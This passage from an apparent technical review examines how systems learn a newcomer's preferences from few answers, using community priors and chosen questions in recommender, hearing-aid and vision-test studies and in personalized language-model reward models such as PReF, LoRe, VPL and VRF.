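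In the third dataset, Letor, both the community prior and the chosen questions improved accuracy, but the dataset's design made this likely. Experts had judged 24 of its 138 documents definitely relevant, 26 partially relevant and 88 not relevant. The simulated readers all preferred a more relevant document to a less relevant one and differed only in how they ranked documents within the same level. They therefore agreed on every pair that combined documents from different levels, which was 5,024 of the 9,453 pairs, or 53%. The researchers also drew the individual differences from a Gaussian, as the model assumes. The result confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence that they hold for real people.

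Birlutiu and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of answers for all three datasets, but they did not calculate from these curves how many answers the community's data saved.

### Finding a favorite sushi

In the sushi test described earlier, Bonilla and colleagues had their system make a recommendation after each answer and scored it by its loss:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{recommended}}}{u_{\text{best}}}$$

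If a diner's favorite is worth 10 and the recommended sushi is worth 9, the loss is 0.1. The researchers averaged this loss over all 5,000 people in the dataset. It is unclear from the wording whether the 50 earlier users contributed about five comparisons per person or about five for each kind of sushi.

Their system began to outperform its two competitors after only a few questions. But the use of other people's answers wasn't the only difference between the systems, so a better model of utility could explain part of the gain.

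In a second comparison, which held more of the system constant, the researchers ran their method once with the importance of each trait and feature learned from earlier users and once with default values. The version with learned values did significantly better. So the community's data helps partly because the system can learn from it which differences between options matter, which is useful even for a new user with unusual tastes.

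The dataset records complete rankings, so the replayed diners never contradict themselves. With consistent answers, a knockout contest finds the favorite among ten options in nine comparisons, without any community data. The community's data can therefore save at most nine answers here, and only the first half of the 16-question test is relevant to that saving. The data could save more if the answers were noisier or the menu were longer.

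### Separating the two gains

A system can use community data to improve its predictions even if it asks random questions, and it can choose its questions well even if it learns from only one person. Houlsby and colleagues tested these two methods separately and together on the five datasets from their comparison of models, this time with up to 1,000 users per dataset.

On the sushi, film and artificial data, each user started with five random answers, and the system could choose from 35 more questions. On the election and soil data, each user started with three answers, and the system could choose from 22 more questions for the election data and 15 for the soil data. The system then asked every user ten questions, chosen either at random or by BALD, the rule based on information gain. The researchers repeated the procedure 25 times. The table shows the share of wrong predictions after the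 ten questions. "Community data" is the model with shared functions and no personal traits.

| Dataset | Neither | Community data only | Chosen questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.268 | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.153 |
| Sushi | 0.212 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.144 |
| MovieLens | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.163 |
| Election | 0.338 | 0.151 | 0.332 | 0.097 |
| Jura | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.138 |

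On the sushi data, community data and chosen questions helped about equally. Community data alone reduced the error by 0.036 and chosen questions alone by 0.033. Together they reduced it by 0.068, or about a third, which is almost exactly the sum of the separate reductions. On the film data, community data helped more than twice as much as chosen questions, and the combined gain was slightly larger than the sum of the separate gains.

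The election data show the largest difference. For a model that learned from one user at a time, choosing the questions reduced the error only from 0.338 to 0.332. Adding community data without choosing the questions reduced it to 0.151, and choosing the questions as well reduced it by a further third, to 0.097. This is probably because a system needs a reasonable estimate of its uncertainty before it can pick good questions, and three random answers from one user aren't enough to provide one. Houlsby, Hernandez-Lobato and Ghahramani (2014), in *Cold-start Active Learning with Robust Ordinal Matrix Factorization*, likewise warn that active learning depends strongly on accurate estimates of the model's uncertainty and of the noise in the data.

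Using a rule to choose the questions mattered more than which rule it was. Across the three models and five datasets, BALD beat random selection every time. It was significantly better than uncertainty sampling in nine cases and significantly worse in two.

The table gives the error after a fixed number of answers, but we can roughly estimate how many answers were saved by comparing it with the team's earlier results. In that earlier experiment, a separate model for each user had an error of 0.187 on the sushi data and 0.217 on the film data after 20 random answers. A model with community data had lower errors, 0.176 and 0.195, after only 15 random answers. Community data therefore saved at least five answers out of 20 on both datasets, not counting any gain from choosing the questions. On the election data, 13 answers with community data gave half the error of 20 answers without it. The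 two experiments used different samples of users and different test questions, so these comparisons are only approximate.

The experiment also doesn't quite test newcomers, because the system questioned all the users in parallel and the community's data grew as each person answered. On the sushi data, the shared model began with about 5,000 answers from 1,000 people and ended with about 15,000. A real newcomer usually arrives after the community's data is complete, which should help, but unlike these users has not yet given any answers, which should hurt. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. It also leaves out the first few questions, where a community prior should save the most answers.

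Two later works come closer to that situation. In 2014, Houlsby and colleagues presented a ratings model that allows the amount of noise to vary. They report that it gained useful information about new users or items from the first question it chose. *Efficient Bayesian active learning and matrix modelling*, a doctoral thesis from Cambridge, applies the same kind of model to psychological questionnaires and reports that active learning can shorten them substantially.

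### What a replay cannot test

A replay can only use questions that somebody has already answered. If the most informative comparison is between two hearing-aid settings that no listener ever heard together, the system can't ask it. Small pools also make random selection look better than it is. On the Jura data, the system chose ten questions out of 15, and a random set of ten would include, on average, two-thirds of the questions the system chose. With a larger pool, the gap between chosen and random questions could well be wider.

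The people in the recordings are also more patient and consistent than a typical newcomer. Birlutiu and colleagues kept only those who had rated the most art images. In the *Car Preference Dataset*, a public collection of comparisons between cars, some people left questions unanswered. The dataset's site also provides a program that removes people who made too many mistakes on control questions. Removing them makes the data cleaner, but a system has to cope with real newcomers, who will also skip questions and answer carelessly.

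At the pace of the listeners tested by Houben and colleagues, 576 comparisons would take nearly five hours, so some of the recorded answers probably came from tired listeners and others from practiced ones. A newcomer answering a first set of ten questions is neither tired nor practiced, so a replay may make those first answers look more or less reliable than they would be.

The order of questions can also matter. A listener may judge a sound differently after a very noisy one than after a clear one, but a replay returns the same answer wherever the question comes in the sequence. This could make active learning look better than it would with live users, because it tends to ask about choices whose outcome is hard to predict. Many of those will be close calls, and a long run of them may tire people faster than a random mix of easy and hard questions. If so, people would make more errors and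 each answer would carry less information, but a replay would not show this.

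## What has been found when real newcomers were asked the questions?

Some real newcomers can't answer the questions they are asked, and others quit before the system has learned anything useful. Replay experiments leave out both problems. Both occur in film recommenders, because these systems ask people to rate films and most people have seen only a small part of the catalog.

### Signing up for film recommendations

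In *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues changed the sign-up process on the MovieLens website for ten days. The site showed each new user pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Of the 351 people who joined, 275 agreed to try an experimental method, and the researchers assigned each of them to one of three rules for choosing films. The other 76 got the site's existing method, which filled each page with one film from a hand-made list of popular titles and nine random ones.

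The popularity rule started with the films that had the most ratings. A balanced rule favored films with many ratings that varied from person to person. The item-item rule used the community's data to predict which films the newcomer had seen. It took its first page from the balanced rule's top 200, then chose films that other people had often rated along with the ones the newcomer had just rated.

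| Rule | New users | Gave up | Average pages needed by those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 91 | 10 (11%) | 1.9 |
| Item-item | 92 | 10 (11%) | 2.3 |
| Balanced | 92 | 13 (14%) | 4.0 |
| Existing method | 76 | 16 (21%) | 7.0 |

The difference between 10 and 13 dropouts is too small to mean much. The existing method's higher dropout rate is also hard to interpret, because everyone in that group had declined to take part in the experiment. The differences in the number of pages are much clearer.

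Rashid and colleagues had also planned to test a rule that ranked films only by disagreement, measured as the entropy of their ratings. They dropped it after a pilot in which two users each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate. Entropy ignores how many people rated a film, so an obscure film whose only ratings are a 1 and a 5 looks like a good question. The Committee criterion would have the same weakness, because an earlier user's model can predict an opinion of a film that the user has never heard of.

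The obvious remedy is to multiply the information in an answer by the chance of getting one. If 40% of users have rated a film and each rating provides 1.5 bits, asking about it yields 0.6 bits on average. A more divisive film that provides 2.2 bits per rating yields only 0.04 bits if 2% of users have rated it. On MovieLens, popularity varied so much that ranking films by this product selected almost the same films as ranking them by popularity alone. So for the live test, the researchers replaced the number of ratings with its logarithm, which gave disagreement among users more weight. Users needed twice as many pages as under the popularity rule.

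The live experiment couldn't show whether the extra effort led to better recommendations, because the researchers had no suitable ratings for checking predictions right after sign-up. They measured accuracy only in a replay with 7,335 existing users who had at least 200 ratings each. For a given number of films shown, the original product of popularity and entropy gave the most accurate predictions, with popularity close behind. But the replay did not include the logarithmic version that live users saw. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the balanced approach improves accuracy but requires extra effort, which combines the accuracy of one rule with the effort of another.

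The replay predicted fairly well which rules would be easy for live users. It also showed that easy questions can be uninformative. Predictions were no better with 57 ratings per user collected by the item-item rule than with about eight collected by random selection. Once someone has rated one *Star Trek* film, the rule tends to select the others, and the system could have guessed most of those ratings from the first.

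A later version of the MovieLens sign-up asked for 15 ratings. This usually took more than five minutes, and some people gave up before they reached the home page, according to *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems* by GroupLens, the research group behind the site.

Newcomers' answers also become part of the community's data. Elahi, Ricci and Rubens found that some common rules designed around the individual user can make a recommender's predictions worse overall. Many rules also performed significantly differently once the evaluation included ratings that users add on their own. A rule that does well in a replay with a fixed community may therefore do less well on a site where people keep rating films.

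### Predicting whether a person can answer

Harpale and Yang (2008) used the community's data to predict which films a newcomer could rate. Morales (2016), in *personalized active learning for collaborative filtering*, a set of slides on their paper, gives the details. As in Jin and Si's model, each person is a mixture of types. The chance that user *u* can rate film *m* is

$$P(m\mid u)=\sum_z P(m\mid z)\,P(z\mid u)$$

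where *P*(*z* | *u*) is the user's share of type *z*, and *P*(*m* | *z*) is the film's share of all the ratings that people of that type have given. Suppose a thriller accounts for 2% of the ratings from thriller fans and 0.5% of those from science-fiction fans. For a newcomer who is 80% thriller fan and 20% science-fiction fan, the formula gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%. The number is small because the shares of all the films add up to one, so it is useful only for comparing films.

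The system multiplies this probability by the score from Jin and Si's rule, which measures how much a rating should improve the estimate of the user's type. In the slides, that score is a negated KL divergence, so it is never positive. Multiplying a negative score by a smaller probability brings it closer to zero, which would favor films the user probably hasn't seen. The results show the opposite, so the experiments presumably used a positive score.

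Harpale and Yang tested the method by replaying the recorded ratings of 300 users from the MovieRating dataset and 600 from MovieLens. The system started with three ratings from each user, then asked about ten films chosen from almost the whole catalog. If the user's record had no rating for a film, the question counted as a failure. The table gives the average number of successful questions out of ten.

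| Rule | MovieRating | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Jin and Si's rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jin and Si's rule with the chance of an answer | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The results for random selection reflect how few films people had rated, about 9% of the catalog in one dataset and 6% in the other. Jin and Si's rule did even worse than random selection, much like the entropy rule in the MovieLens pilot. Replays that offer only films the user has already rated, as in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, can't reveal this problem. Harpale and Yang's replay overstates it, because people have often seen films they never rated, so a live user could have answered some of the questions it counted as failures.

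The comparison also doesn't include a popularity rule. In the live MovieLens experiment, people who saw the most popular films first could rate about half of them, giving ten ratings after about 19 titles. Harpale and Yang's personal predictions did about as well on MovieLens. The two experiments are too different to rank the methods, but they leave open how much personal prediction adds over popularity. In the live experiment, users of the item-item rule could rate more films on the second page than anyone else, but they needed slightly more pages overall than users of the popularity rule.

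Another approach is to ask questions that people can answer without knowing every film. In *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler (2014) extract the main patterns of taste from other users' ratings and have the newcomer choose repeatedly between two sets of sample films. Someone who recognizes only a few films in each set may still be able to choose. A system can also learn from a newcomer's failure to recognize a film, as Golbandi and colleagues' trees do.

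### Comparing hearing-aid settings by ear

Hearing-aid systems mostly avoid this problem because they can play both options. SoundSense Learn, a feature of some Widex hearing aids, varies the amplification in three frequency bands, and the wearer uses a phone app to choose which of two settings sounds better (Hearing Review, 2019). The wearer can do this in the café or car where the sound is unsatisfactory, while a clinic can only imitate such places.

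In *Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach*, Jensen, Hau and colleagues had 20 people with impaired hearing adjust amplification by repeatedly comparing settings in 12 sound scenarios. Participants judged the settings by audio quality, listening comfort or speech clarity. The algorithm estimated each person's best setting from their own preferences, so the study does not show whether a community's data would help.

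The evidence from daily use has the same limitation. *Artificial Intelligence in Audiology*, a 2024 review, reports a survey of 118 experienced users, of whom 53 had used SoundSense Learn. More than 70% of those 53 reported an improvement in at least one listening environment, and 80% would recommend the feature. But we can't tell from their satisfaction whether they would have reached an equally good setting with fewer comparisons if the system had started from other people's choices. Some may also have been pleased just to control the sound.

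Two studies by WSA, the company behind the Signia and Widex brands, add evidence that listeners fall into groups that a community prior could use. WSA compared the two brands' sound processing online with 248 listeners and in real life with 28 participants. HearingTracker reports that the online listeners compared paired recordings in ten listening situations, and that the real-life participants were experienced hearing-aid users on a guided walk. In both studies, participants strongly preferred one of the two designs.

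The company also found that clinicians essentially could not predict a person's preference from their hearing loss, age, lifestyle or experience with hearing aids. Houlsby and colleagues' replays support this, since personal traits made predictions worse on all their real datasets. If this is right, a clinic can't use a newcomer's file to place them in a group and has to play them some sounds. However, WSA sells both designs, so it benefits from the conclusion that different people need different ones.

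### Earlier participants' data in a vision test

The most direct live test of a community prior comes from research on eyesight. The test measures perception, not preference, so it is evidence only about the statistical method. A contrast sensitivity test finds the faintest contrast a person can see in patterns that range from coarse to fine. Researchers describe the resulting curve with four numbers, such as its peak and width.

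*A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (Kim, Pitt and colleagues, 2014) combined a prior learned from earlier participants with a rule that picks each pattern by information gain. The researchers first tested the combination in a simulation based on the measured curves of 147 people, 67 of whom had amblyopia (lazy eye) in the tested eye. They used a mixture of two Gaussians as the prior because they expected two groups. They left out one person at a time and generated artificial answers from that person's curve.

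The researchers counted how many trials each method needed to gain as much information as a test with random patterns and no earlier data gained in 200. Using earlier data alone reduced the number to 152, choosing the patterns alone reduced it to 62, and doing both reduced it to 43. Choosing the patterns saved far more trials in a long test, but earlier data helped more at the start. The test with earlier data and random patterns stayed ahead of the one with chosen patterns and no earlier data until trial 34. A good starting estimate from earlier data could therefore matter more than well-chosen questions for someone who will answer only ten.

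The combined method also correctly identified 90% of eyes with amblyopia after 30 trials, compared with 53 when it chose the patterns without earlier data. But the simulated patients behaved exactly as the model assumed, apart from random errors.

Two years later, Gu, Kim and colleagues, in *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to adaptive vision testing*, tested the method on real people. Ten students with normal or corrected vision identified letters of varying size and contrast, once in bright and once in dim conditions. The computer mixed together trials from four versions of the test. One version started from a very broad prior, and the other three used priors learned from 100 earlier participants under bright conditions, dim conditions, or a mixture of conditions. Each version had 50 trials of three letters each.

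With the matching prior, the estimate before the first trial was already as accurate as the broad prior's estimate after 20 to 30 trials. Earlier data had saved about as many trials in the simulation, 19 in reaching the information target and 23 in recognizing amblyopia. The agreement is only approximate, because the simulated test had two possible answers per trial and the live one had ten letters to choose from. Gu and colleagues also didn't know the students' true sensitivity, so they estimated it from all 200 trials under each condition, including the trials they were evaluating.

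The dim-condition prior gave little benefit in bright conditions, and after several trials its estimates were worse than those from the broad prior. The mixed prior was nearly as good as the matching one. In a simulation of the same ten people, it reduced the error after ten trials by 4.3 decibels in bright conditions, compared with 4.6 for the matching prior and 0.3 for the dim-condition prior. In this case, a prior from a varied community therefore protected against a bad mismatch with little loss of accuracy.

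In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues varied the number of earlier participants. They again tested ten people, five of whom had taken part in the first experiment. Priors based on 5, 12, 30 or 100 earlier participants all gave better early estimates than the broad prior, and differed only slightly from each other. The differences were clearer in a simulation, where after ten trials data from five people gave about 70% of the improvement gained with data from 100, and data from 30 people gave 97%.

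Five people might be far too few for a preference model. The vision model has only four parameters per person, and the researchers chose groups of earlier participants that were about as representative as a typical sample of that size. In the simulation, which used random groups, the error varied much more between groups of five than between groups of 30. A model with forty preference weights would have many more correlations to learn, and people's tastes may vary in less regular ways than their eyesight.

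Researchers were slower to put the method into regular use. *Evaluation of the precision of contrast sensitivity function assessment*, published in 2017, estimates that using earlier data makes the vision test about 30% more efficient, but lists applying the method to a tablet version of the test as future work.

All the versions in Gu and colleagues' experiments chose their letters by information gain, so the comparison shows the benefit of the prior but not of choosing the questions. The MovieLens experiment compared ways of choosing questions, but measured effort rather than the accuracy of the resulting predictions. Neither study tested the combination of community data and chosen questions that did best in Houlsby and colleagues' replays. Recent work on recommenders also still relies on recorded ratings. For example, *Active learning algorithm for alleviating the user cold start problem*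 (De Pessemier, Willems and Martens) evaluated a new question tree offline on two datasets.

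## How do language-model reward models adapt to a new user?

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and people disagree about which answer is best. Developers usually teach a language model what people like through a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. They train the reward model on pairwise comparisons from many people, using its score as the utility in the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the language model to write responses with high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

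A reward model that gives each response a single score averages over people who disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question for which 51% of people prefer response A and 49% prefer response B. Always giving A disappoints 49% of people every time, while giving A 51% of the time disappoints everyone about half the time. If the system knew who was asking, it could satisfy everyone. The trained scores also don't show whether people disagree. The Bradley-Terry model fits these answers with a score difference of ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, and it would learn the same difference if everyone were nearly indifferent between A and B.

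### Basis rewards

A separate reward model for each person would avoid the averaging but needs far too many answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Their system, PReF, instead uses a network that outputs a few scores for each response, called basis rewards. Each person is a short list of weights on those scores:

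$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, the φ functions are the basis rewards shared by all users, and *w* holds user *u*'s weights. Houlsby and colleagues' shared preference functions have the same structure, but this model replaces their Gaussian processes with a neural network so that it can read text. Two other groups, including Barreto and colleagues, proposed nearly the same design in 2025.

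Suppose there are two basis rewards, brevity and formality. Response A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for formality, and response B scores −0.5 and 1. A user who gives brevity a weight of 1 and formality a weight of 0.2 values A at 1 and B at −0.3, and so picks A with probability 0.79. A user with those weights swapped values A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, and picks A with probability 0.33.

The network learns whichever basis rewards best explain the earlier users' choices, without being told what those rewards should measure. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the responses at the two ends of each learned dimension. Some of the descriptions, such as informal versus formal, closely matched traits the researchers had built into the data.

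For a new user, the system freezes the network and fits only the weights. Each comparison then reduces to a list of numbers, *d*, the basis rewards of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w}\; \sum_t \ln\sigma(w\cdot d_t) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The problem has a single best solution, which a computer finds in a fraction of a second. PReF used six or eight basis rewards, so ten or twenty answers can go a long way.

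The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero, so PReF starts by giving the two responses in every pair equal odds of being preferred, as Houlsby and colleagues' model without traits does. PReF learns from the community which differences between responses matter, but not what a typical person prefers.

### How PReF learns its basis rewards

Training has to estimate both the basis rewards and the earlier users' weights, but only their product affects the predictions. For example, doubling every basis reward and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. If training starts from random values, it can settle on a poor solution, and different runs give different results.

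PReF starts from a better guess. It arranges the earlier users' answers in a table, with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 or 0 for the choice. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table:

$$A \approx U\Sigma V^{T}, \qquad \Lambda_0 = U\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad \Phi_0 = \Sigma^{1/2}V^{T}$$

Λ₀ holds each user's starting weights, and Φ₀ holds the starting difference in basis rewards for each pair. PReF trains the network to reproduce Φ₀, then adjusts the network and the weights together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. It penalizes large user weights to stop the scale from drifting.

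The starting guess is crude because it treats users' answers as utilities. Suppose two users always choose the shorter response, coded as 1, and a third always chooses the longer one, coded as 0. The SVD finds one pattern and gives the first two users equal positive weights on it. It gives the third user a weight of zero, as if that user were indifferent to length, so the later adjustment has to make the weight negative.

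Shenfeld and colleagues tested the SVD and the penalty by training ten models with different random seeds. Accuracy varied much more between runs without the SVD, especially for new users, and removing the penalty also increased the variation.

The method requires many people to judge the same pairs, but most public datasets lack this overlap. PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, has none. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate PRISM's 1,500 participants, based on their profiles, and collected 50 simulated judgments for each pair.

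### Choosing the next pair of responses

PReF shows the new user the pair whose difference in reward it knows least precisely. It measures its knowledge with the matrix

$$H = \beta I + \sum_{s}p_s(1-p_s)\,d_s d_s^{T}$$

where the sum runs over the questions already answered, *I* is the identity matrix, and *p*ₛ is the predicted probability of the user's choice under the current weights. Among the candidate pairs, it picks the one with the largest value of

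$$\sqrt{d^{T}H^{-1}d}$$

*H* is the negative Hessian of the penalized log-likelihood, so it measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the estimate. Suppose β is 1, and the user has answered four questions about brevity, each with a difference of one unit and a predicted probability of 0.5. The four answers each add 0.25 to the brevity entry of *H*, raising it from 1 to 2, while the formality entry stays at 1. Another brevity question scores √(1/2) = 0.71 and a formality question scores 1, so PReF chooses the formality question.

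Shenfeld and colleagues derive the rule from a confidence set, a region that contains the user's true weights with high probability. A pair's score is proportional to the largest possible error in its predicted reward difference if the true weights lie in that region. Their proof requires a region whose size grows exponentially with the number of basis rewards, so it guarantees little about how large the error is. But this growth multiplies every pair's score by the same factor, so the ranking of pairs doesn't change.

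The inverse of *H* is the approximate covariance of the user's weights, so the rule is close to Birlutiu's short form of variance reduction. It lacks only the factor *p*(1 − *p*) for the candidate question. With that factor, a pair with a predicted probability of 0.95 would count for less than a fifth as much as an equally uncertain pair at 0.5. PReF treats them alike, so it may ask questions whose answers are easy to guess. It also does not use disagreement among earlier users.

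PReF can generate new questions instead of choosing from a fixed pool. The most informative direction is the eigenvector of *H*⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, and PReF can have a language model write one response that scores high in that direction and another that scores low.

### What PReF's experiments found

Most of the tests used simulated users. In a dataset called Attributes, GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two of fourteen traits, such as preferring concise or humorous responses. After only five answers from a new user, PReF predicted that user's choices better than a single reward model for everyone did. Fifteen answers to chosen pairs of responses gave the same performance as more than 40 answers to random pairs.

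One experiment on the simulated PRISM users compared PReF with instructions that the real participants had written for their language models. According to a language-model judge, responses based on those instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten.

For the human study, the team recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the answers to learn the person's weights. Each of the other 15 pairs had a response in the default style of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and a revision of that response. The system produced many revisions with random traits and showed the one that scored highest under the volunteer's weights.

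The volunteers preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This test used 15 answers, although Shenfeld and colleagues advertise results from ten. Among the 25 participants whose individual results they plot, some almost always preferred the personalized version, while others were close to indifferent. The basis rewards came from the simulated Attributes users, so what the network learned from them carried over at least partly to real people.

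The study doesn't show how much of the 67% depended on the personal weights. Some volunteers might have preferred a revised response no matter whose weights had selected it. A comparison with revisions selected by another volunteer's weights would have tested this. No group of volunteers answered random questions either, so the evidence for choosing pairs comes only from simulated users.

### Weights that must sum to one

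*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of basis rewards but requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards.

This constraint lets LoRe make predictions before the user has answered anything. If every basis reward favors response A over response B, LoRe predicts that any user will prefer A, whereas PReF starts at even odds. But no weight can be negative, so LoRe needs separate basis rewards for people who like formality and people who dislike it. PReF can represent both with one basis reward and weights of opposite sign. LoRe also can't represent a user whose preferences are stronger than those in any of the basis rewards.

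Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user is a random mixture of ten existing reward models. In TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, 40 paid workers had each compared many pairs, and the researchers treated half of the workers as new users. For PRISM, they used the real participants' choices, with 643 earlier users and 643 new ones.

LoRe predicted new users' choices better than a single shared model on all three datasets. On PRISM, it was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the shared model. That gain is surprisingly large, given that LoRe had on average fewer than four comparisons from each new user.

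### More people or more answers from each?

Barreto and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget of comparisons among raters, the people who supply the training data. They consider a model's average loss, a measure of prediction error scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With *m* raters who each make *n* comparisons, the gap between the loss on the training data and the true loss across the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

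$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{a}{n}+b\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The number *a* is how much the loss varies from question to question for the same person, and *b* is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more answers per rater shrinks only *a*/*n*, while adding raters reduces the effect of both *a* and *b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.04, *b* is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, and the developer can afford 1,000 comparisons.

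| Raters | Comparisons from each | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Even infinitely many answers from the same ten raters would leave the bound at 0.27. By this measure, the best plan is to ask as many people as possible one question each.

But that plan would be a poor way to learn basis rewards. The bound describes how accurately the training data measures a given model's error, not how much the data reveals about each rater. If everyone answers only one question, the system can't learn whether people who like short responses also like informal ones. Yang and colleagues' example with three questions shows the same problem.

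Barreto and colleagues also show that when all users agree, a model that distinguishes between them has no advantage and may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

In the main experiments, each simulated user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With 32 learned basis rewards and ten answers from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of new users' choices. An ordinary reward model, trained without knowing which rater made each choice and then given a last layer refitted to each new user, did no better than a model with no personalization. The basis has to be learned from data that records which rater gave each answer, although an anonymous number for each rater is enough.

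### An encoder that can ignore the user

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't fit weights to a new user. Instead, a network called an encoder reads the user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a list of numbers, *z*, that describes the person. Another network, the decoder, computes the reward from the prompt, the response and *z*. The system trains both to maximize

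$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\ln P(\text{answers}\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big[q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big]$$

where *D*ᵤ is the user's comparisons, *q* is the encoder's distribution and *N*(0, *I*) is a standard Gaussian. The KL term discourages the encoder from storing more about the user than it needs for its predictions.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the encoder often stores no information about the user. The decoder can predict many choices from the text alone, so if the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian for every user, the KL term drops to zero with little loss of accuracy. The system then becomes a single reward model for all users, a failure known as posterior collapse.

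To detect it, Kim and Kim counted the dimensions of *z* that differ between users. They tested VPL on simulated users of four types, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. They used two language models and three values of β, and no dimension differed between users in any run. With the smaller language model, VPL was right 57.0% of the time and an ordinary reward model 57.1%. On an easier dataset with two types, up to 91% of the dimensions differed between users, but VPL was still no more accurate than an ordinary reward model.

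To fix encoder collapse, Kim and Kim create an imaginary user with opposite tastes by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a real user's comparisons. They then run the encoder on the swapped comparisons. A collapsed encoder gives the same output for both users, while in a working one the mean of *z* changed sign and the variance stayed the same. Kim and Kim add a penalty that pushes the encoder toward this mirrored pattern, and they change the encoder and decoder to help preserve it. On the four-type data, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.6% with the smaller model and from 57.1% to 62.2% with the larger one. With two types, the gain was about one percentage point.

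PReF has the mirror property automatically, because reversing every answer in its logistic regression reverses the sign of every weight. VPL still matched PReF after five answers on Shenfeld and colleagues' Attributes data, where the simulated tastes were clear-cut. But VPL stopped improving at ten answers, while PReF kept improving up to twenty.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

PReF uses its uncertainty to choose questions, but like LoRe, it predicts from a single estimate of the user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes VRF, a system that combines basis rewards with an encoder. The encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian, and VRF merges these into a single Gaussian for the user, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each basis reward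 has its own Gaussian in the same space, and the closer it is to the user's, the more weight that reward gets.

Merging always reduces the variance, even if the comparisons contradict one another. Contradictory answers instead tend to place the user between several basis rewards, which spreads the weights out. If the basis rewards then disagree about a pair of responses, VRF makes a more cautious prediction:

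$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where *m* is the weighted average of the differences in basis rewards between the two responses, *s*² is their weighted variance, and π is the usual 3.14. Suppose a user has equal weights on two basis rewards, one of which favors response *a* by 3 and the other response *b* by 1. The average difference is 1 and the variance is 4, so the predicted probability is 0.65 instead of 0.73.

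VRF also uses the community more fully than PReF does. During training, it pulls each user's Gaussian toward the mixture of the basis Gaussians, which acts as a community prior with several peaks. When Lee and colleagues replaced this mixture with a standard Gaussian, accuracy for new users fell from 95.1% to 91.4% on PersonalLLM and from 61.6% to 60.3% on PRISM.

They also reran LoRe and a single shared model, and got quite different results from those of Bose and colleagues. The table gives the share of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly.

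| Dataset | Shared model (Bose and colleagues) | LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Shared model (Lee and colleagues) | LoRe (Lee and colleagues) | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per earlier user | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

In Lee and colleagues' runs, LoRe did worse than the shared model on two of the three datasets, and its ten-point advantage on PRISM disappeared. PReF did even worse on PersonalLLM, with 81.1% accuracy for new users, compared with 94.4% for the users in its training data. Differences in setup may explain part of this. Bose and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a large, frozen reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a much smaller language model. Each team also compared its own system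 with others', which tends to favor the team's own system.

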